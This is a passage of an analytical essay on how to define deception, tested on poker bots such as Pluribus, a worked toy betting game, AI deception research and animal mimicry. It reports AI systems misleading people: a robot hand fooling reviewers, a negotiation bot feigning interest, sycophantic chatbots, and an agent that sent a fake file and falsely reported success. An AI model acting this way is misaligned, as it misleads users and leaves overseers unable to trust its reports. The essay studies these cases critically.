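# Functional and intentional definitions of deception, and whether game-playing programs deceive

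## The question, and a small betting game to test answers on

Pluribus is a computer program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University and described it in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). It played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than a million dollars in their career. It finished ahead by about five dollars a hand, if each chip were worth a dollar (Facebook AI, 2019).

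Like the professionals, Pluribus bluffs. It sometimes bets heavily on a hand that would probably lose if the players showed their cards. The Wall Street Journal article *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019) describes one example. Pluribus held the ace and two of clubs, which never made even a pair. It bet $800 after the first three shared cards, $2,400 after the fourth and its last $6,550 after the fifth. Linus Loeliger, the one opponent still in the hand, had a pair of kings. He called the first two bets and folded to the third, giving up a pot he would have won.

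The subheading of that article called the skill on display "deception". Brown described bluffing differently in *Pluribus*, a BBC News report on the program. He called it "mathematical behaviour" and said that the bot "doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest" and that a bluff is just the way to make the most money.

Nobody disputes what happened in the hand. Pluribus learned to bluff by a method that adds up payoffs and need not represent what Loeliger thinks. Whether such a program can still deceive Loeliger depends on what deception is. Brown's wording does not settle the question, because it was inconsistent. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Brown said that the AI "knows" its opponents will fold if it bets only on good hands, which sounds as if the program does have a picture of other minds. Both remarks may be shorthand for something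 in the program's arithmetic.

Three families of definition give different answers. Under the behavioural definition, a deceiver systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and needs no mental state to do so. Under the functional definition, deception is behaviour, or a trait, whose function is to mislead. Its function is the effect for which selection or reinforcement favoured it. Under the intentional definition, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. The causal-game definition is a mathematical version of the intentional one. It uses a causal graph of a game and identifies agents' beliefs and intentions by how they would act if facts or outcomes were different.

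Similar programs have appeared since Pluribus. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a superhuman program for two-player hold'em that uses the same equilibrium ideas. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which learned the board war game Stratego by playing against itself and searching ahead during play. In Stratego, far more is hidden from each player than in poker.

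### Some terms from game theory

Poker is a game of hidden information, since each player holds cards that the others cannot see. In chess, both players see the whole board, and a good move is good however often a player makes it. In poker, as Facebook AI explained, the value of an action depends on how often the player chooses it and its alternatives. Opponents fold to a large bet from someone who never bluffs, but they call the same bet, made with the same cards, from someone who bluffs constantly.

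For this reason game theorists analyse whole strategies rather than single moves. A strategy, which computer scientists often call a policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can distinguish. So a player who cannot tell whether a bet comes from a strong hand or a weak one has to respond to both in the same way.

A mixed strategy chooses at random between actions with fixed probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the sensible mixed strategy is to play each option a third of the time, because an opponent can exploit any other pattern. Darren Elias, a poker professional who lost to Pluribus, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) that the program's main strength was its use of mixed strategies. He said human players try to do the same, but most cannot randomise properly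 and consistently.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players of rock-paper-scissors choose at random with equal chances, neither can do better by switching strategies. Brown and Sandholm explain that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and the rules favour neither side, a player using an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium solver is a program that computes an approximate equilibrium strategy, usually by playing against itself.

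Pluribus fits that description only loosely. With six players, equilibrium play no longer guarantees against losing, and Brown and Sandholm had no proof that their method would reach an equilibrium, so they judged the program by its results against strong humans. But the method is a variant of one that does reach equilibrium with two players, and Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents' habits.

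### The betting game

Real poker is too large to check a definition against by hand. A much smaller game keeps the bluff and loses nearly everything else.

Two players, A and B, start with 2 chips in the pot. A receives a strong or a weak hand with equal chance, and only A sees it. B's hand always beats the weak hand and loses to the strong one. A can check, which ends the betting, or bet 2 chips. If A checks, the players compare hands and the winner takes the pot. If A bets, B can fold, which gives A the pot, or call by adding 2 chips. After a call, the players compare hands and the winner takes all 6 chips.

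This is a special case of Basic Endgame, a model in Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* in which the opening stake, the size of the bet and the chance of a strong hand can take any value. Ferguson and Ferguson call A's two pure strategies "honest" (betting only strong hands) and "bluff" (betting every hand). These names introduce moral vocabulary, but the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

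To solve the game, we count each player's result as the chips they take from the table minus any chips they added after the start. A's and B's results then add up to 2 in every deal. When a bet is called, the winner's result is 4 and the loser's is −2.

With a strong hand, A always bets. Checking earns A 2 chips, while betting earns 2 if B folds and 4 if B calls, so betting never earns less.

B's decision after a bet depends on how likely A is to be weak. Write q for that probability. A fold earns B nothing. A call earns 4 if A is weak and loses 2 if A is strong, which makes it worth

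4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2

on average. That is positive when q is above 1/3 and negative when q is below it. At exactly 1/3, B has no reason to prefer either action.

The value of q is up to A. Suppose A bets a weak hand with probability x. Strong bets make up 1/2 of all deals and weak bets make up x/2, so among the bets that B sees, the share of bluffs is

q = (x/2) / (1/2 + x/2) = x / (1 + x).

This equals 1/3 when x = 1/2. If A bluffs with half of the weak hands, B does equally well on average by calling or folding.

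The same reasoning gives B's calling probability, c. With a weak hand, A earns 0 by checking. If A bets instead, A earns 2 when B folds and loses 2 when B calls. The bluff is therefore worth 2(1 − c) − 2c = 2 − 4c on average, which equals the 0 from checking when c = 1/2.

In equilibrium, A bets every strong hand and half of the weak ones, and B calls half of the bets. No other pair of strategies is stable. If A bluffed more often, B would call every bet, and A would do better to stop bluffing. If A bluffed less often, B would fold to every bet, and A would do better to bluff every time. In eight typical deals, A holds four strong hands and four weak ones, and bets all of the strong hands and two of the weak. Two of the six bets B sees are bluffs, so after any bet, B's probability that A is weak is 1/3.

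What does A earn? A strong hand brings in 2 or 4 with equal chance, which averages 3. A weak hand averages 0 whether A checks or bets. Strong and weak hands are equally common, so A earns 1.5 per hand and B earns the other 0.5. The averages for the pure strategies show how the result hangs together:

| A's average result | B folds to every bet | B calls every bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bets only strong hands | 1 | 2 |
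| A bets every hand | 2 | 1 |

If A mixes the two rows equally, A averages 1.5 in either column, and therefore against any mixture of them. B cannot lower that average even with full knowledge of A's strategy, so A could tell B "I bluff with half of my weak hands" and lose nothing. Guazzini and Vilone (2009), in *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*, note the general rule that an opponent gains no advantage from working out an optimal randomised strategy.

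If A never bluffs, B can adapt by folding to every bet, and A's average drops to 1. Bluffing is therefore worth half a chip per hand to A. In equilibrium, bluffs earn nothing on average, the same as checking. The gain comes from A's strong hands, because B has to allow for bluffs and so calls half of the strong bets. Guazzini and Vilone quote two motives for bluffing from von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory. The first is to give a false impression of strength when weak, and the second is to give a false impression of weakness when strong. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, the second motive accounts for all of A's gain.

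At least one formal definition of a bluff, read strictly, excludes A's bet with a weak hand, which is the textbook example of a bluff. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) requires that the hand be weaker than an observer would on average infer from the bet, and that the bet earn more than the passive alternative. A's bet meets the first condition, since B thinks a strong hand twice as likely as a weak one. It fails the second, since betting and checking both earn zero. Changing "more than" to "at least as much as" repairs the definition.

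Začiragić and colleagues also trained two programs against each other on a small form of poker, one by a method from game theory and the other by trial-and-error learning. Both programs bluffed. The game-theoretic one did so more often, but about the same share of each program's bluffs made the opponent fold. They conclude that bluffing comes from the game rather than the algorithm. Two programs playing one small game would be weak evidence for such a general claim on their own, but the algebra above also supports it, because it doesn't depend on how A arrives at the strategy.

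An equilibrium player also misses chances to win more. Suppose B folds to three bets in four. A could then average 1.75 by bluffing with every weak hand. The equilibrium strategy still earns only 1.5, because its bluffing rate does not adjust to the opponent.

The game is similar to the hand against Loeliger. Poker lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general rule for a bet of S times the pot, which is that the opponent should call with probability 1/(1 + S) and the bettor should make S/(1 + S) bluffs for every strong bet. In this game S = 1, so both figures are one half. Pluribus's last bet was $6,550 into a pot of $7,200, or about nine tenths of the pot, so under this rule an opponent in Loeliger's position should call about 52 per cent of the time. By that standard, folding a pair of kings was not a blunder. The match is only approximate. Ferguson and Ferguson warn that two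 real players would hardly ever agree on the chance of a strong hand, and that the caller's own cards carry information that the simple model leaves out.

### What makes the case hard

Suppose that in one deal A has a weak hand and bets, and B folds. The bet lowers the probability B assigns to A's hand being weak from 1/2 to 1/3. Because the hand is weak, this moves B's belief away from the truth. B has folded the better hand and given up a pot of 2 chips, but would have called after seeing A's card. It is natural to say that the bet misled B.

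Yet B has made no mistake, because one bet in three is a bluff and B assigns that a probability of 1/3. B is a calibrated opponent, meaning a player whose probabilities match the true frequencies, given the other player's strategy. B is misled about this hand despite being right about how often A bluffs. A definition of deception that requires a false belief must therefore specify whether assigning a probability of 2/3 to something false counts as one, and whether the relevant belief is about the hand or about A's habits.

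In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) start from the ordinary idea that to deceive someone is to cause them to believe something untrue. They then ask whether announcing a mixed strategy is deceptive, since randomising hides the next move. They acknowledge that earlier work often models deception as randomisation, with the bluff in a three-card version of poker as the standard example. In their view, however, randomising is only unpredictability, and a player whose mixed strategy is fixed and publicly known is not deceiving anyone. They reserve the word "deception" for cases where a player builds an expectation over many rounds and then breaks it, like a pool shark who loses a few games on purpose before playing for money.

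Under that ruling, A does not deceive B, but the ruling is a stipulation. Ahmadi and colleagues need a baseline for measuring how much a pool shark gains, and a fixed, announced strategy works well for that. They don't argue against someone who looks at the single hand and sees a player tricked out of a pot. The ruling also doesn't clearly cover Pluribus, whose strategy was fixed but not public. The professionals had to infer it from play, and Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play poker for money.

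A could make the same bets by tossing a coin with each weak hand, by looking up the number 1/2 in a table, or by imagining B's thoughts and trying to frighten B into folding. The bets alone don't show which method A used, a problem that also arises in research on poker-playing language models. According to *Poker Arena* (2026), the record of actions alone cannot separate a deliberate bluff from a weak hand bet by accident, so its scoring has a second model read the player's written reasoning. *Readable Minds* (2026) likewise counts plain bluffs separately from bluffs that an agent makes because its model of the opponent predicts a fold. A solver leaves no written reasoning, only its strategy and the calculation that produced it.

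## Deception defined by its effects on others

One way around this problem is to define deception without mentioning the deceiver's mind. In *AI Deception*, a survey later published in the journal *Patterns*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define it behaviourally, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They argue that by this standard a range of AI systems, including Pluribus, have already learned to deceive people.

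### The three clauses

The word "systematic" excludes accidents, such as a chatbot getting one date wrong. Park and colleagues look for a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to produce false beliefs and makes sense as a way of promoting some outcome, often one connected with the system's training.

The definition doesn't specify how often false impressions must occur to form a pattern, or which actions to count together. In the betting game, A systematically induces false beliefs if we count only the bluffs, because every bluff moves B's belief about the hand away from the truth. If we count all the bets, A probably doesn't, because four of every six bets come from strong hands, so someone who took each bet as a sign of a strong hand would be right two times in three.

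The only mental states in the definition are the victim's "false beliefs." Park and colleagues write that the false beliefs AI systems cause are easy to observe. That is plausible when a chatbot's user comes away repeating a myth, but less so in poker, where an opponent like B may have only a probability estimate rather than a definite belief.

The last clause, "some outcome other than the truth", separates deceivers from sincere sources that make mistakes. A weather service with a faulty thermometer may mislead its readers every day, but it aims to be accurate. In games, the clause doesn't exclude any program built to win, because winning is an outcome other than the truth.

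Park and colleagues also word the link between the false belief and the outcome in two ways, saying that the system causes false beliefs either "in the pursuit of" the outcome or "as a means to" it. The second wording is stricter because the false belief has to help bring about the outcome. One of their examples fits both wordings. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it whenever human reviewers approved of what they saw. The reviewers watched from a single camera angle, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. The robot was rewarded because the reviewers were mistaken. Park and colleagues point out that it did not need to be aware that anyone was watching.

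A's bluff also counts as deception under either wording, at least when B folds because the bet made a strong hand seem more likely. Other examples in the survey count only under the looser wording.

### Why they leave out intention

We usually explain human deception in terms of the deceiver's beliefs and desires. Park and colleagues think it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, and they don't want to wait for an answer before studying deception. They write that their interest is "more behavioral than philosophical" and that debates about definitions will be little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs across society.

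Omitting intention from the definition affects which programs count as deceptive. Heather Roff, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, had already explained why in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*. Roff writes that intending to deceive requires a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others want, intend and are likely to do. A system without that ability cannot truly deceive if deception requires intention, but if it doesn't, many existing programs can.

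Instead of asking about intention, Park and colleagues ask whether we would classify the same pattern of behaviour as deceptive in a human. But when we classify human behaviour, we do ask about intention. Thormann (2026) gives an example in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. It is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday. She tells John that it is Tuesday, he laughs at her, and she shows him the phone to stop him laughing. John now believes that it is Tuesday, and his false belief serves Mary's purpose, which has nothing to do with the date. We would still say that Mary made a mistake rather than deceived him, because she believed it too.

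The human test therefore reintroduces intention, unless we agree to judge people by outward behaviour alone. Someone who watched a human make Pluribus's three bets against Loeliger might well call them deceptive, but probably because they would assume the player meant to frighten Loeliger into folding. Whether Pluribus meant to do so is the question in dispute.

In an appendix to the survey, Park and colleagues offer a fallback argument for readers who think deception requires beliefs and goals. They draw on functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. (This is a different idea from the functional definition of deception.) On one version of functionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A program could then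 have beliefs and goals if they were the best explanation of its behaviour. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a rival version is stricter and requires internal representations that have a meaning and cause behaviour. They think their definition is usable whichever version is right.

But the fallback also weakens the case for leaving intention out. If AI systems have beliefs and goals, we could apply the ordinary intentional definition to them, and some of the survey's examples would not meet it. A language model that believed a myth and passed it on would be in Mary's position.

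### What the game-playing examples rest on

Park and colleagues base their claim about Pluribus on one hand in a video from Carnegie Mellon University. Pluribus did not have the best cards but made a large bet of the kind that usually indicates a strong hand, and the other players folded. (The survey also describes Pluribus as a champion of "heads-up", or two-player, poker, but its achievement was in six-player poker.) The hand is good evidence that the bluff worked but weaker evidence of a false belief, because a fold doesn't show what the player thought. In the betting game, for example, B folds half the time while giving a bluff a probability of 1/3.

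Park and colleagues' second example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war video game in which neither player can see the whole map. They say AlphaStar learned to feint, sending forces to an area as a distraction with no intention of attacking there. They cite one 2019 article, by Piper, and describe no particular match. A feint is also hard to identify from the moves. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals and colleagues, 2019), the AlphaStar paper, describes games of about ten minutes with thousands of actions each. An army that advances and then turns back may have been a decoy, or the program may have abandoned a real attack when the situation changed.

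Park and colleagues add that such skills helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8 per cent of active players. That figure comes from the later of two versions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that a preliminary version challenged two top professionals in January 2019, and that the version that reached the game's highest league followed in October. A feint by the earlier version would therefore be little evidence of how the later one won. The survey does not report what the opponents believed in either case.

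The facts are clearer for the third example, a negotiation program. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each player had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points for the whole collection, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The program first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. One version then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator and adjusted itself based on its score. Another planned ahead by drafting ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the best average result. A third version did both.

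Lewis and colleagues read the conversations and found cases where the program showed interest in items worth nothing to it, then later gave them up as a supposed compromise. They concluded that it had learned to deceive without anyone designing it to. They could be sure its interest was false because they knew exactly what each item was worth to the program, whereas nobody can be that sure about AlphaStar's troop movements.

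The researchers did not measure how the program's feigned interest affected its partner. They recorded each side's score, how often the two agreed, and whether a different deal could have helped one side without hurting the other. Against people, the plain imitator averaged 4.7 points to its partner's 5.8, while the version that also practised and planned ahead averaged 4.6 to 4.2. The second version outscored its partner, but its own average did not rise, because the share of conversations that ended in agreement fell from 76.5 to 57.2 per cent. None of these figures isolates the effect of the feigned interest. Asking people afterwards which items they thought the program wanted would have tested for false beliefs directly.

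Lewis and colleagues also defined deceit more strictly than Park and colleagues do, writing that it requires hypothesising the other agent's beliefs. Their planning program predicted what its partner would say next, which may or may not count as hypothesising the partner's beliefs.

The evidence that someone formed a false belief is stronger for the robot hand than for any of the three game-playing programs. The reviewers approved of a grasp that never happened, and it is hard to see why they would have done so unless they believed it had.

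### A definition with a signaller and a receiver

Under Park and colleagues' definition, a deceiver need not gain anything from the false belief. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, add a gain and spell out the steps, borrowing from the theory of animal signals. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if

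1. the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain,
2. the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, at least for someone with limited reasoning powers, and
3. the belief is out of line with the signaller's own belief, whether or not it is false.

Chen and colleagues call the definition functional, but its three conditions concern effects, not how the behaviour arose, so it belongs with the behavioural definitions.

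We can test the conditions against every bet in the betting game. B does equally well by calling or folding, so either response is rational and the second condition always holds. We measure the gain below against what A would have earned by checking.

| A's hand | B's response | Gain to A from betting | Which hand B thinks likelier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Fold | 2 chips | Strong (wrong) |
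| Weak | Call | −2 chips | Strong (wrong) |
| Strong | Fold | None | Strong (right) |
| Strong | Call | 2 chips | Strong (right) |

A bluff that makes B fold meets all three conditions. If B calls, the same bluff fails the first condition, even though B's belief is the same in both cases. The phrase "potential gain" may be meant to include failed attempts, but then we need to know which possible gains count.

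In the last row, A bets a strong hand, B calls, and A gains. B's belief differs from what A knows, because A is certain of the hand and B is not. If any difference puts a belief "out of line", A has deceived B by betting a strong hand, even though the bet moved B's belief towards the truth, from 1/2 to 2/3. We can avoid this odd result by requiring that B think the wrong hand is more likely, or that the signal move B's belief away from the truth. Chen and colleagues say elsewhere that deceptive signals systematically induce false beliefs, which suggests the second requirement, but their three numbered conditions don't include it.

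Another difficulty is that the definition is supposed to make no assumptions about mental states, yet its third condition refers to the signaller's belief. The card a poker program holds can easily substitute for its belief, but a language model may have no substitute that definite.

Chen and colleagues also concede that functional definitions suit single acts such as bluffs and mimicry better than situations with several receivers or long deceptions in which the deceiver keeps adjusting to the victim. They consider it essential to analyze intention when a system's hostile goals are explicit or its written reasoning suggests a strategy.

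### Error, imitation and sycophancy

The two definitions classify an example from Thormann differently. Suppose no seahorse emoji exists, but people on several internet forums claim one does, and a language model has learned from the forums to represent the claim as true. When a user asks about the emoji, the model answers that it exists and links to a forum post, and the user believes it. Thormann uses the example against two other behavioural definitions, Tarsney's and Dung's, but it applies here too. The model will mislead everyone who asks, and its training rewarded something other than truth, such as predicting text or pleasing users. This is deception under the looser wording of Park and colleagues' definition, but Chen and colleagues can call it an error because the user ends up believing a claim that the model represents as true.

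Comparing the customer's belief with the signaller's also allows a case to count as deception when the customer's belief is true. Suppose a program's records wrongly show that a payment failed, but, to get a good rating, the program tells the customer that it went through. Park and colleagues would find no deception, since the customer's belief is true, while Chen and colleagues could count it. Most people would probably side with Chen and colleagues on both cases, and their definition gives the better answer in both because it refers to the signaller's belief.

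*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, uses a record of what the system had seen in place of its beliefs. The benchmark gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, under pressures such as service limits and corrupted files. Another model then compared each agent's report with what the agent had observed and done up to that point. In one task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote a text file under the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. Only the second agent's report counts as deceptive, since an honest report of failure never does. An agent is treated as knowing the feedback from one turn only from the next turn on. Like Park and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues leave intention out, and they judge whether a report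 is misleading without measuring whether it misled anyone.

They also distinguish deception in a social game, where it may be expected, from deception about a routine task, where it breaches the trust of a user who relies on the agent's account. This distinction matters for poker, but neither Park and colleagues' definition nor Chen and colleagues' three conditions include it.

Language models often repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. Park and colleagues count this imitation as a form of deception. They argue that a model which answers questions by imitating text has a goal other than the truth, so its regular falsehoods are deceptive. The two wordings give different answers here. The model causes false beliefs while pursuing something else, but those beliefs don't help it predict text, since it would have predicted the same words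 if nobody had believed them. Imitation is therefore not deception on the stricter wording, though Park and colleagues use that wording when they argue that it is. They do flag imitation and sycophancy as disputable, since the system may not "know" that it is misleading anyone.

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, is harder to classify. In one experiment that Park and colleagues describe, Perez and colleagues gave language models a short biography of a user and then asked a political question. The models tended to give the opinion expected of someone with that background, such as support for gun control when the user was a Democrat. If the goal is approval, a user's mistaken belief that the model sincerely agrees may well help to win it. But Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more sycophantic, while more reinforcement learning did not increase sycophancy.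 Park and colleagues take this as a hint that sycophancy may be a sophisticated kind of imitation, in which case the argument about knuckles applies again. For Chen and colleagues, whether sycophancy is deception depends on whether the model has its own view that differs from the one it gives.

Chen and colleagues have a further test for borderline cases, under which false output is deceptive if it becomes more likely when it benefits the system, recurs in similar contexts, and demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does. Falsehoods that only occasionally happen to benefit the system are errors, or what philosophers call "bullshit", meaning talk that is indifferent to the truth. The test is sensible, but it goes beyond effects. Asking whether a pattern is learned or optimised means asking where the behaviour came from, which is the question behind the functional account.

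### A system that reports by coin flip

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows why effects alone may be too little. Imagine a system that tosses two fair coins. The first decides whether it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it will admit to having done so. There are four equally likely results:

| First coin | Second coin | Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
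| Trade | Admit | True |
| Trade | Don't admit | False, and hides a trade |
| No trade | Admit | False, and confesses to nothing |
| No trade | Don't admit | True |

The system misreports its conduct half the time. In a quarter of cases, it makes an illegal trade and conceals it. Anyone who judges deceit only from the record of events will call those cases deceitful, even though the result of the second coin flip, which determined whether the report was accurate, had no connection to the trade, the profit or the user.

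Applied carefully, Park and colleagues' definition correctly classifies the system as not deceptive. A user who trusts the reports will often be wrong, but the coins aren't pursuing any outcome. The definition is easy to misapply, though, because a reader who sees only the concealed trades can imagine a motive. Chen and colleagues' three conditions do worse. A single concealed trade can satisfy all of them if the system profits whenever a trusting user leaves a hidden trade alone. Their further test excludes this case, because the system denies trading half the time whether or not it has anything to hide.

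Player A may also toss a fair coin to choose which weak hands to bet, but the payoffs determine the odds A needs. If the bet were half the size of the pot, the equilibrium rate would drop to a third, and A would need a different coin. Nothing similar determines the odds of Shkolnikov's second coin. So random choice is not evidence that a bluff is innocent, and we have to ask why the odds are what they are. Shkolnikov accepts that poker bluffs differ from the coins in this way, because misrepresenting a hand can raise a player's expected winnings.

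### The defence that the definition is for classifying risk

Park and colleagues want to identify which systems regulators should worry about, not to explain behaviour, and for that purpose a pattern of false beliefs in others may be enough. Tarsney, whom Thormann quotes, defends a similar definition on the same grounds, arguing that a system that can talk people into harmful choices "poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head". Shkolnikov accepts this, remarking that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers. He concludes that Park and colleagues' definition can be useful for classifying risk but is too coarse for identifying mechanisms.

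It's a good defence, but mechanisms still matter to risk. Thormann argues that a system can adapt its behaviour to each listener if its internal states track what the listener believes and guide it towards causing a false belief. Such a system is therefore more likely to succeed than one that produces the same falsehood for everyone. The remedies also differ. Park and colleagues hope for "AI lie detectors" that compare a system's output with its internal representation of the truth. Such a detector might catch a model whose output contradicts that representation, but it would find no mismatch in a model that had absorbed the myth about knuckles. Correcting that model would require better training data. For poker the mechanism matters less, since Loeliger would have lost the same pot to the same bets however Pluribus chose them.

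## Animal mimicry and deception without a mind

Many animals that mislead others have nervous systems too simple to plan a deception, but biologists still call what they do deception. Philosophers who want one definition for people and animals therefore need a criterion other than intention, and nearly all of them test their proposals on the same insect.

### A predator's flash and a harmless snake's bands

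Male fireflies of the genus Photinus flash as they fly at night. A perched female of the same species answers with a flash after a delay typical of that species, and the male flies down to mate with her. Females of another genus, Photuris, also answer Photinus males and eat the ones they catch.

Naturalists had suspected for years that Photuris females lure Photinus males by imitating the flashes of Photinus females before Lloyd (1965), in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*, reported seeing it. Lloyd was looking for Photinus females by imitating the males' flashes with a pocket torch, and five times a Photuris female answered. One in Virginia waited 5.5 seconds before flashing and one in Illinois waited 2.2 seconds, and each delay matched that of the Photinus species at that site. In Florida, Lloyd watched one female for half an hour while she answered twelve passing males. Eight came within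 a metre before she stopped answering. The twelfth landed about 7 centimetres away, and after a few more flashes she was holding him and chewing on him.

Catching one male in twelve seems to be fairly normal. In *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024) followed hunting females in a Mexican forest for three weeks. The female exchanged signals with at least one Photinus male in 83 of their 92 observations, but only 9 observations ended in a capture. They did not mark the females, so they may have watched some of them more than once. Lloyd's later capture rates for another Photuris species ranged from 4 to 54 per cent, depending on the prey.

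The Mexican males were wary. They often hovered within a metre of the female for minutes, exchanging flashes with her, and dropped out of reach when she moved. The females pressed their lanterns against the leaf, perhaps to hide how large they were, and usually went dark before attacking. It remains unclear how closely their hunting signals match those of Photinus females, which some of the same researchers had not yet measured when they wrote *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* (2022).

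Other animals are harmless but gain by looking dangerous, which biologists call Batesian mimicry. Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, studied turtle-headed sea snakes near Nouméa in New Caledonia. These snakes eat fish eggs and have almost no venom. About four in five are black. The rest have bands and look like the highly venomous sea snakes in the same bays. Small fish flee from the banded snakes but attack the black ones.

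Over 18 years the team caught 1,427 individual snakes. When a colour form made up an unusually large share of the population, its share tended to fall by the next year, and unusually rare forms tended to recover. Shine and colleagues interpret this as mimicry that works best when it is rare, and they think the predators involved are sea eagles and large fish. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Marked snakes of all three colours survived equally well, so any protection probably comes in the first months of life. And if a form's share is high one year partly by chance, it will tend to be lower the next year whatever the predators do.

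### Why mimicry pays less as it spreads

Selection could produce the firefly's trick without any female ever needing to understand why the males come. A Photuris female whose flashes attract more males eats better, and she also gets from her prey a chemical defence that she cannot make herself and that protects her eggs. Daughters who inherit her way of flashing benefit in the same way.

Photinus males keep approaching answering flashes because a male who ignored them all would be safe from Photuris but would hardly ever mate. Responding is worth the risk as long as enough of the answers come from Photinus females, so the false signal works only if enough signals are honest.

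The same dependence explains why mimicry loses value as it becomes common. Suppose a predator gains 1 unit from eating a harmless banded snake and loses 9 from attacking a venomous one. If a share m of the banded snakes is harmless, an attack is worth

m − 9(1 − m) = 10m − 9

on average. Below 90 per cent, predators do best to leave banded snakes alone, and the mimics are safe. Above 90 per cent, it pays to attack anything with bands, and the bands become a liability. Real predators learn by trial and error, so the change is more gradual. As *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* explains, mimicry becomes less effective as mimics increase relative to models, the animals they resemble. A population can then settle at a mixture in which mimics and non-mimics do equally well.

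B faces the same kind of decision in the betting game, where bluffing becomes unprofitable once more than a third of bets are bluffs.

Selection also acts on the victims, which may be why Photinus males hesitate. Maquitico and colleagues cite the life–dinner principle, which holds that prey are under stronger pressure to improve than predators because a predator that fails loses only a meal, while prey that fails dies.

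### Skyrms: misinformation, benefit and cost

In the 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception without mentioning minds. Under his definition, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state of the world or raises the probability of a different one. Misinformation is deception if senders use it systematically, to their own benefit and at the receiver's expense. Birch (2019) quotes and discusses this definition in *Altruistic Deception*.

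The probabilities here are the real chances of each state given that the signal has occurred, so they don't depend on the receiving firefly having any opinions. Suppose a male flashes over 100 places. Six hold a Photinus female, two hold a Photuris female, and the rest are empty. Both kinds of female always answer in the same way.

| What is there | Chance before an answer | Chance after an answer |
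| --- | --- | --- |
| Photinus female | 6% | 75% |
| Photuris female | 2% | 25% |
| Nobody | 92% | 0% |

If a Photuris answers, her flash raises the probability that a Photinus female is waiting from 6 to 75 per cent, though no such female is there. Skyrms measures the information in a signal as the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, so the flash carries log₂(75/6), or about 3.6 bits, in favour of something false. The flash is deceptive because it misinforms the male and leaves the Photuris better off, and him worse off, than if he had known who was answering.

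A's bluff in the betting game also qualifies as deception under Skyrms's definition. When A bets with a weak hand, the bet raises the probability of a strong hand from 1/2 to 2/3. If B could see the card, B would always call, and A would get −2 chips and B 4. In equilibrium B calls only half the time, so A averages 0 and B averages 2. The bluff therefore leaves A 2 chips better off and B 2 chips worse off than if B were fully informed, although it earns A no more than checking would. A bet with a strong hand only raises the probability of the truth, so it carries no misinformation. Skyrms's definition therefore doesn't count that bet as deception, an awkward result that Chen and colleagues' three conditions seemed to allow.

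### Artiga and Paternotte: what the behaviour is for

Skyrms's definition of deception requires that a misleading signal benefit the sender and harm the receiver. Without these conditions, every misleading signal would count as deception, including honest mistakes. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, think these conditions are the wrong way to exclude such mistakes. People tell lies that help the listener, lies that hurt the liar, and spiteful lies that hurt both. If these are deception in people, a general definition should not rule them out in animals. Artiga and Paternotte admit that they found no real animal examples and had to make some up.

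Many deceivers send no signal. A stick insect, for example, looks like a stick, and passion flowers carry structures that resemble the eggs of Heliconius butterflies. The butterflies, whose larvae eat the plant, avoid what look like eggs.

Their alternative is the functional account. A state, which may be a behaviour, a feature of the body or a statement, is deceptive if and only if

1. it has the function of causing misinformation in another, or of keeping a piece of information from them, and
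2. it succeeds.

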